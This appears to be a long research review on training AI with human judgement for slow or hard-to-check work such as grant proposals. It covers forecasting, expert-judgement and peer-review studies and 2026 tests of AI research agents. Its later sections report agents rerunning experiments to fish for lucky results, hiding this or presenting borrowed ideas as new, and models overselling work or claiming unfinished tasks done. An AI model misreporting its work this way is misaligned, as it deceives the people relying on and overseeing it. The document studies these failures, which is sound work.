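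Newer methods also train the model to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web before forecasting, and it matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed human forecasters, who revise their estimates as news arrives. Their model forecast each event on several earlier dates, and they scored every forecast against the eventual outcome, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks. On new questions with several possible answers, the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771.

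Ye and colleagues' method gets more training out of each slow result. The funder could have a model forecast an old project's success at the proposal stage, after the first year and after the second. The model would learn less from these forecasts than from forecasts of three separate projects, however, because the same piece of luck could determine whether all three were right.

The longer the delay, the harder it is to replay the past fairly. Turtel and colleagues could use a fairly recent model trained before the answers were known, because their questions took between a few days and several weeks to resolve. To replay a three-year project from the beginning, the funder would need a model whose training data ended at least three years ago. A newer model's training data would include later developments in the field, even if it didn't include the project's outcome.

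Forecasting also needs a question with a clear answer, such as "Will this coating double the battery's life by 2029?" The question "Will this project have been worth funding?" is too vague, because different reviewers might use different tests to answer it. A funder could ask several narrow questions about each proposal and decide openly how much each should count.

Finally, nobody had chosen the events in these studies to fool the forecaster. But if the funder used forecasts as rewards, training would push its model towards proposals whose chances the forecaster overestimated, and the funder could correct the forecaster against real results only about once every three years.

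### Rating a simulated outcome

*RLHS* proposes showing evaluators of a shopping assistant a simulated result before they rate the assistant. The theory is that a customer's first impression depends partly on what the assistant has led them to expect, and that false promises stop raising its ratings once customers have seen what their purchase would be like.

The researchers used language models to play the customers and simulate the outcomes during training. They then tested the assistants with 200 people. Each person had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen, and rated the assistant before and after learning whether they had bought such a product.

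| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value was −1 for a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price available divided by the price paid. Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so these ratings did not show that one of them was leading customers into bad purchases.

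*RLHS* argues that the simulation does not have to be accurate. If the simulator sometimes gets a television's features wrong, the assistant cannot exploit the error by describing the television differently, because the simulator never receives the description. This is an advantage over asking people to guess the outcome.

The argument is weaker for research proposals, because the proposal sets out the experiment to be simulated. The funder could hide the persuasive text and give the simulator only the experimental plan, but the model could still learn to choose plans that the simulator overrates. Bansal and colleagues' results show that even small computer experiments are far from fully predictable, and a three-year project also depends on people, equipment and discoveries made elsewhere.

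### When the better theory looks worse

All these methods assume that the eventual result shows whether the idea was good. Dwarkesh Patel challenges that assumption in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on his website. He argues that better scientific theories have sometimes looked worse than their rivals for decades or centuries.

Patel's main example is the theory that the Earth moves around the sun. By his account, the model that Copernicus published in 1543 predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, which astronomers had been refining for centuries. It was also no simpler, because Copernicus disliked one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices and needed extra circles to do without it.

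A reward based on predictive accuracy in 1543 would have favoured Ptolemy's model over Copernicus's. Copernicus's model did explain naturally why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, and it implied that Venus has phases like the moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But a rival model by Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth, implied both of these too. Unlike Brahe's model, Copernicus's also implied stellar parallax, a slight shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars during the year as the Earth moves. Nobody managed to measure this shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus's book.

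Patel also shows that the same kind of reasoning can succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A reviewer who had learned from the discovery of Neptune would have had good reason to fund the search for Vulcan.

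It is just as hard to judge whether a scientist should persist with a theory when the evidence seems to contradict it. In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole numbers. Chlorine's was about 35.5, and better measurements gave 35.46, which looked even worse for his theory. Almost a century later, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights. Patel concludes that reinforcement learning cannot easily train models to make large conceptual breakthroughs, because nobody can recognise one soon enough to reward it.

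His own examples show, however, that scientists do not have to wait for the decisive test. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, published by 1619, and Newton's theory of gravity, published by 1687, made the sun-centred theory far more convincing long before 1838. Patel accepts that astronomers made progress before then, and credits this to a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody understands well enough to write down.

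That objection applies to rubrics, but a model can learn some judgements that experts cannot explain, as happened with the investors' labels at Bridgewater. The shortage of examples is a greater difficulty. Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers, while changes as large as the one Copernicus began are very rare. Every current model's training data also includes how the famous ones ended, so the funder could not fairly test a model by replaying them.

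Patel's argument does not rule out all learning from delayed results. Most researchers ask narrower questions, such as whether a coating makes a battery last longer, and can often answer them in a three-year project. If one proposal in a hundred contains an idea that will look wrong for decades, the funder will mislabel that one in its records but may still label most of the others correctly.

How much this matters depends on how unequal the benefits of research are. Suppose 99 proposals are worth 1 each and the exceptional one is worth 200. A judge that accepts the 99 and rejects the exception is 99% accurate but loses two-thirds of the total value. If the exception is worth only 5, the loss is about 5%. Patel's examples show that such exceptions occur, but they don't establish how much of science's value comes from them.

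For the exceptions, Patel recommends supporting many stubborn researchers with different convictions, since nobody can tell in advance which is right. He thinks a community of AI scientists will need the same variety. The funder could reserve part of its budget for proposals that its reward model scores badly but that at least one knowledgeable person strongly supports. Separate reward models like those in *TIGER* could preserve these differences in taste, whereas a single judge trained on everyone's citations would tend to average them out.

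## What research on experts and forecasters says about getting good judgement from people

Hospitals, armies and research funders have long relied on opinions they cannot yet check. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared many such opinions with what later happened, and several groups have designed procedures to improve them. If one of these procedures worked for every task that is slow or hard to judge, developers could use it to collect ratings for RLHF.

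### When experience makes intuition reliable

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the experts had. Gary Klein, who studied fire commanders, formed a much better opinion of experts. The commanders usually considered only one plan, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones, and they rarely needed another.

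Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who shared Meehl's doubts, to explain the difference. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the situation offers cues that regularly go with a particular outcome and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns, for example, could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not say how, but researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases. Some of these cues had not appeared in any medical or nursing publication.

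Even long experience does not help a stock trader much if there are no cues to learn. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that sorted occupations by how well their experts performed. Livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers, intelligence analysts and psychiatrists did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but bad at noticing signs of fraud.

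A reviewer of research proposals probably belongs on both lists too. Someone who runs experiments every week gets prompt feedback on whether a method works, but very little on which projects will matter in three years. The funder could ask such reviewers whether the planned measurements are feasible, and be more cautious about their opinion of the whole project. It can't rely on the reviewers to say where their skill ends, because Kahneman and Klein found that people feel confident in their intuitions whether or not those intuitions come from skill.

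Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often guessed correctly which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his guesses and did not wash his hands, so he was infecting them. A funder could make a milder version of this mistake if it gives money only to the proposals its reviewers like. Some will succeed because they had the money, and the reviewers will take this as proof of their judgement.

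### Scoring forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. His results, published in 2005, showed that the experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argued that the experts did poorly because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict.

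Tetlock's later work shows that people can predict some political events over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date, and updated them as news arrived.

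The organisers used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 70% chance that a new battery coating will pass a safety test by June. If it passes, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it fails, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Like the logarithmic reward used to train forecasting models, the Brier score favours honest probabilities. If the chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

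$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster can't change. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, whether the forecaster is lying or mistaken. Over many questions, the score also shows who is accurate.

Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2014 that three measures had made volunteer forecasters more accurate: giving some a short course in probability, letting some work in teams, and putting the top 2% of the first year's forecasters into elite teams. Their Good Judgment Project did so well that IARPA dropped the competing university teams after two years.

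This is the strongest evidence that organisers can find and develop good judgement in a field where experts had a poor record. But most questions had an answer within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. The funder's three-year projects fall between these two time horizons.

Finding the best forecasters also takes many results. The funder would need about 200 pairs of proposals with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling a reviewer who picks the better proposal 60% of the time from one who guesses. A reviewer who judged 20 pairs in every three-year round would take thirty years to reach that number.

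### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke found a way to score experts without waiting for the event they are asked about. Experts answer the organisation's questions along with test questions from the same field, and their scores come from the test questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. People have used the method to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

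For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert would see results close to the first row of this table:

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
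|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious expert | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly or worse by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody gains much by giving uselessly wide ones. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the cautious expert would get about 6,000 times as much weight as the overconfident one. In practice, the method usually gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is very low.

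Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They set the weights with about four-fifths of the test questions and used the rest to compare the weighted answers with a plain average of the experts. The weighted answers did better in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration and precision. Most of the gain was in precision, as the weighted answers gave much narrower ranges than the plain average but were somewhat less well calibrated on the held-back questions.

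The funder could test reviewers with questions about finished experiments whose results are not yet public. It would then have to assume that reviewers who predict those results well are also good at choosing three-year projects. People make the same kind of assumption when they expect AI models' skill at checkable tasks to carry over to tasks that are harder to check. The assumption can fail, as it does for an auditor who is good with invoices but bad at detecting fraud.

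### Rounds of anonymous answers

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine experts' opinions without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. The experts answer a questionnaire separately. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then change their answers. The organiser repeats this until the answers settle, without scoring anyone.

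In an early use of the method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody has ever learned whether the final range was right.

Other studies used questions whose answers researchers could check. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of these studies asked for almanac facts or short-term forecasts, where some members are likely to know more than others and can move the group towards the right answer. But if the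 reviewers of proposal B all distrust its unfamiliar method, reading one another's reasons may only make them more certain.

### Rewarding honesty without knowing the truth

In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a scoring rule for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as matters of taste. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

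$$\text{score for answer } k = \log\frac{x_k}{y_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for that answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 30% of reviewers say that proposal B will succeed, while the average prediction was that 20% would say so. Each reviewer in that 30% scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The other 70% were predicted to make up 80%, so each of them scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

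The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A reviewer who likes B will usually expect more support for it than a reviewer who dislikes it. The reviewer who likes B will therefore think the group is likely to underestimate B's support, and that honestly reporting a preference for B offers the best chance of a high score. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start with the same assumptions about how opinions vary.

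The method seems to work in practice as well as in theory. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reported that it made answers more honest in surveys where the researchers knew roughly what honest answers would look like. Prelec's laboratory has also applied it to art, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *bayesian truth serum*.

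However, the reviewers who liked B get the same score of 0.41 whether B succeeds or fails. The score would help the funder if reviewers were hiding their real opinions, perhaps to protect a colleague. But if they sincerely overrate familiar methods, their ratings will still be biased.

### Two committees for the same paper

Conferences and research funders cannot quickly score their reviewers, so they usually collect several opinions and let the reviewers discuss them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how reproducible its decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

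In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021, after the conference had grown more than fivefold, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with 77% if both had chosen at random.

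The disagreement extended beyond borderline papers. For 24 papers, one committee voted unanimously to accept and the other unanimously to reject. When the committees chose outstanding papers for special presentations, one picked 29 and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have produced about one match. Such disagreement about the best papers is a bad sign for RLHF, because training pushes a model towards the outputs that reviewers would score highest.

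Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors also disagreed, about a third of the time, when they ranked the quality of papers they had written together.

The committees could have agreed and still been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Seven years after running the 2014 experiment, they compared reviewers' scores with the number of times other researchers had cited each paper. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

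Citations measure quality imperfectly, and splitting the papers into two groups by score weakens any correlation within each group. Reviewers were still somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

The correlation with citations also depended on what reviewers were asked. They had separately said whether each paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers these answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also found easier to use. Rewarding a model for reviewers' confidence would be dangerous, because a model can learn to write clearly about a bad idea.

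Cortes and Lawrence also argue that inconsistent mistakes by reviewers are better than consistent ones. One committee may accept a good paper that another rejected, and many papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 soon appeared at other respected conferences. RLHF removes this protection, because a single reward model scores every output and so repeats its mistakes.

### How well grant reviewers agree

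Reviewers of grant proposals judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and compared how 43 reviewers judged the same group of 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers in either their scores or their written critiques.

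Elizabeth Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score. But three weaknesses might mean a good score from one reviewer and a bad score from another. The psychiatrists also held different standards for chatbot replies, but the NIH reviewers differed in the strengths and weaknesses they found as well.

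NIH reviewers normally meet to discuss their scores. In an earlier study, *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues filmed four panels reviewing applications from the same pool. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Discussion raised average agreement within a panel from 0.09 to 0.67, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

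Three reviewers on one panel announced a final score of 4 for the same application, on the NIH scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed it to 5. Another panel, whose reviewers had started with the same average of 3.0, finished at 3. Each panel had developed its own understanding of the scale, so agreement among its members didn't show that they had judged the application's quality correctly.

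Making the scores more reproducible would take many more reviewers. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals. The average score of three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers and, by the same calculation, reaching 0.75 would take about 36.

Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that the reviewers were counting past publications and grants, which is easy to do consistently but may be a poor guide to the new project. A reward model would probably learn this kind of cue first, because it correlates most strongly with the ratings.

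These results may make reviewers look worse than they are. Every proposal in Forscher and colleagues' experiment and in the filmed panels eventually won funding, sometimes after revision, so the proposals probably differed little in quality. Reviewers seem somewhat more reliable on ordinary applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. At those levels, it would take 8 to 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75.

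Choosing different reviewers would not help much. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so the funders could not solve the problem by removing the few who consistently disagreed with the others. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less. Specialists may notice things that others miss, but hiring them does not by itself make judgements more consistent.

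People may judge a little more reliably when asked to rank things instead of rating them. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* reports a reliability of 0.59 when reviewers ranked applications and 0.54 when they rated them. In a later phase, the figures were 0.38 for ranking and 0.25 for rating. This supports the usual practice in RLHF of asking for comparisons.

Not every funder reports poor agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers of European Union research fellowships and training grants agreed closely, even before they discussed the proposals. This may be partly because the proposals were generally strong. If nearly every proposal deserves between 85 and 95 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be close even if they rank the proposals differently.

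Researchers have used much the same data to reach opposite conclusions about whether peer review scores predict results. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better review scores led to more publications and citations. The economist Pierre Azoulay concluded that "the NIH is doing a pretty good job" in The Scientist's *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*. A year later, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalysed only the grants that had scored in the top fifth, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these would be most productive.

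Both findings can be true if reviewers recognise weak proposals but can't rank strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35% of the time on the top ones. Chance probably explains part of the gap, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. If the pattern is real, RLHF could teach a model to avoid the faults of weak proposals, then stall once its proposals are too good for reviewers to rank.

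### Can judgement improve without outcomes?

Practice, tournaments and Cooke's weights improve judgement by comparing it with results. Panel discussions and the Bayesian truth serum don't need results, but they produce agreement and honesty, which don't guarantee accuracy. This may mean that nothing can make judges more accurate unless somebody eventually learns the right answers.

Delphi is a partial exception, because its groups became more accurate without anyone telling them how they had done. Prelec found a clearer one when he adapted his method with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), they recommended choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, even if most people reject it.

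The best-known example of the method asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% say yes. Those people expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. The average prediction might then be that 75% will say yes. "No" gets 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method picks "no", the correct answer. Across questions about state capitals, skin lesions, the prices of artworks and other subjects, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

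This is a counterexample, because it can correct a mistake that most people share, which averaging cannot do. *Collective Revelation* goes further in theory, with a mechanism that also doesn't require knowing the truth and is meant to reward honesty and allow for some experts being better informed. But somebody in the group has to have the right information. If a few reviewers of proposal A know that its instrument gives false readings and that their colleagues haven't heard about this, the funder could learn of the problem from their predictions, but the method can't reveal it if no reviewer knows.

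Another counterexample comes from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein describe. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's judgements from the test scores, without using the patients' true diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

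The clinicians were inconsistent and might judge the same test scores differently on another day, while the formula applied each clinician's usual reasoning every time. A reward model also imitates people's judgements, so for the same reason it may be more accurate than the raters who trained it. But if a clinician gave too much weight to one of the tests, so did the formula. Goldberg's patients also did not change in response to the formula, whereas a model in training changes its outputs to score higher on the reward model.

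So judgement can improve even without known outcomes when the group already has the knowledge it needs, but that knowledge is obscured by inconsistency or an uninformed majority. These procedures cannot give reviewers knowledge that they all lack. Researchers needed questions with known answers to discover that the procedures worked, so the funder would first have to test them on old proposals, as it would with critics and debates.

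## Are models improving at work that people find hard to judge?

If poor human judgement holds back training, each new model should eventually write better programs than the last, while its research proposals stay about as good as before. Mathematics doesn't have this obstacle, because mathematicians can check results step by step. In 2026 AI settled long-standing conjectures, for example by finding counterexamples.

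AI research is a good place to look for a stall because it mixes work that is easy to check with work that is hard to judge. A program can measure how well a new training method performs, but deciding which method to try, or whether a result is worth publishing, takes judgement. Several groups tested AI agents on such research in 2026. Most of these tests measure how good models are now, which is easier than measuring whether they are improving.

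### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

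On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Even Sol's small improvement seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to.

A reader who saw only the agents' write-ups would probably have overrated the work. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

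Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without naming it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original SDPO, even though they no longer had to come up with the idea. This suggests that putting an idea into practice was an obstacle too.

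These failures are only weak evidence that human judgement is the bottleneck, because a program could score every attempt, so developers could train models on similar tasks with a verifiable reward. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, even though many new ideas for training methods fail. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and think models would have scored far worse a year earlier.

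### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people review AI agents' research instead of scoring it automatically. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote. These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could notice faults that an ordinary conference reviewer might miss.

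The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The lower-scoring paper was meant to find a way to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and argued that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

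Much of the trouble came from the agents giving up on ideas too early. The other agent, which studied the personas that language models can adopt, had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Neither spent even half of its $3,000.

Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the study. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may already judge research better than they produce it. If so, developers could use an AI judge's verdicts as a reward to train models to do research.

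However, both papers were bad, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Training a model to score well with that tool would have rewarded drafts of papers that experts later rejected.

When Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, it failed in much the same way. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. It honestly reported a negative result, although the same model had inflated its results in Epoch's test. Epoch had given it a numerical score to beat, which may have encouraged the inflation, but a couple of runs are too few to establish this.

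Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They did find one sign of improvement. In earlier trial runs, Opus 4.8 did not reason before answering, and its papers were too poor to send to the reviewers. The researchers could not test Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had limited. That limit may also explain part of Fable 5's low score in Epoch's test.

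### Newer tests

In later tests, models were also weak at tasks that call for judgement. METR, which evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take people and finds the length at which models begin to fail. In its earlier results, this length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November.

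METR's update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models did better on the everyday work of a research organisation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested them on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on Epoch's rubrics. In an earlier trial, AI had failed every task that one Epoch researcher took from his own job. Comparing the two results may overstate progress, because the tasks differed and earning part of a rubric is easier than completing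 a task. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still answer "not yet" on whether AI can do the staff's jobs.

Choosing a worthwhile research question also remains difficult for models. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and gave them low marks for novelty. These judgements are hard to interpret because the study did not compare the AI reviewers' decisions with human reviewers'.

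Models can also fail at research that a program scores. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 the data and scoring programs from published papers, but not the papers' methods. The agent improved on older methods in only 1 of 15 evaluations. Its faults included impatience and overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which resemble the faults of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges, in which they had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures.

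A lack of reliable human judgement can't explain all these failures, because some of the tasks had automatic scores. Long projects involve more decisions that can go wrong, and new ideas often fail even when capable researchers propose them.

### Work that looks better than it is

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his own experience of giving models long and difficult tasks. He found that they often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they had not. On conceptual and written work that no program could check, they seemed to "barely try at all". In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, and it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked models directly whether they had followed all their instructions,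 they typically admitted at once that they had not.

Greenblatt observes that models seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than at doing it well. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, and he suspects that the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. Asking a second AI to review the work helped only partly. Runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewer's assessment could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress.

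This is one expert user's testimony, based mostly on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and supplemented by what other people told him. He says he gives models harder tasks and more freedom than most users do, and that this makes the faults more common and more visible. His report is good evidence that the behaviour occurs, but it does not show how often it occurs in ordinary use or how quickly it is changing. He found Opus 4.6 better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work. He thought it about 70% likely that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

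METR found a related problem in programming. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and tests check whether each fix works. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced research on how success on this benchmark translates to real-world effectiveness. METR then found that maintainers, the people who look after such software, would not accept many of the fixes that passed. Maintainers must be able to read the code and keep it working for years, which the tests do not measure. Scores can therefore overstate how useful models are, even in a field known for good automatic checks.

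### Progress that a pass mark hides

People can also overlook real progress. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed AI debate. In the 2018 experiment, a small image-recognition program has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. They plan their moves by searching ahead, much as a chess program does.

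The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts:

| Models | Typical result |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Lost track of the task early |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the image classifier correctly but made other serious mistakes |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Left out the hardest parts or got them wrong |
| o1 | Built a genuine search and debate in one of three attempts |
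| GPT-4.1, o3 | Looked mostly right but contained subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Largely succeeded in most attempts, and GPT-5.6 in all three |

One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign, which made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent.

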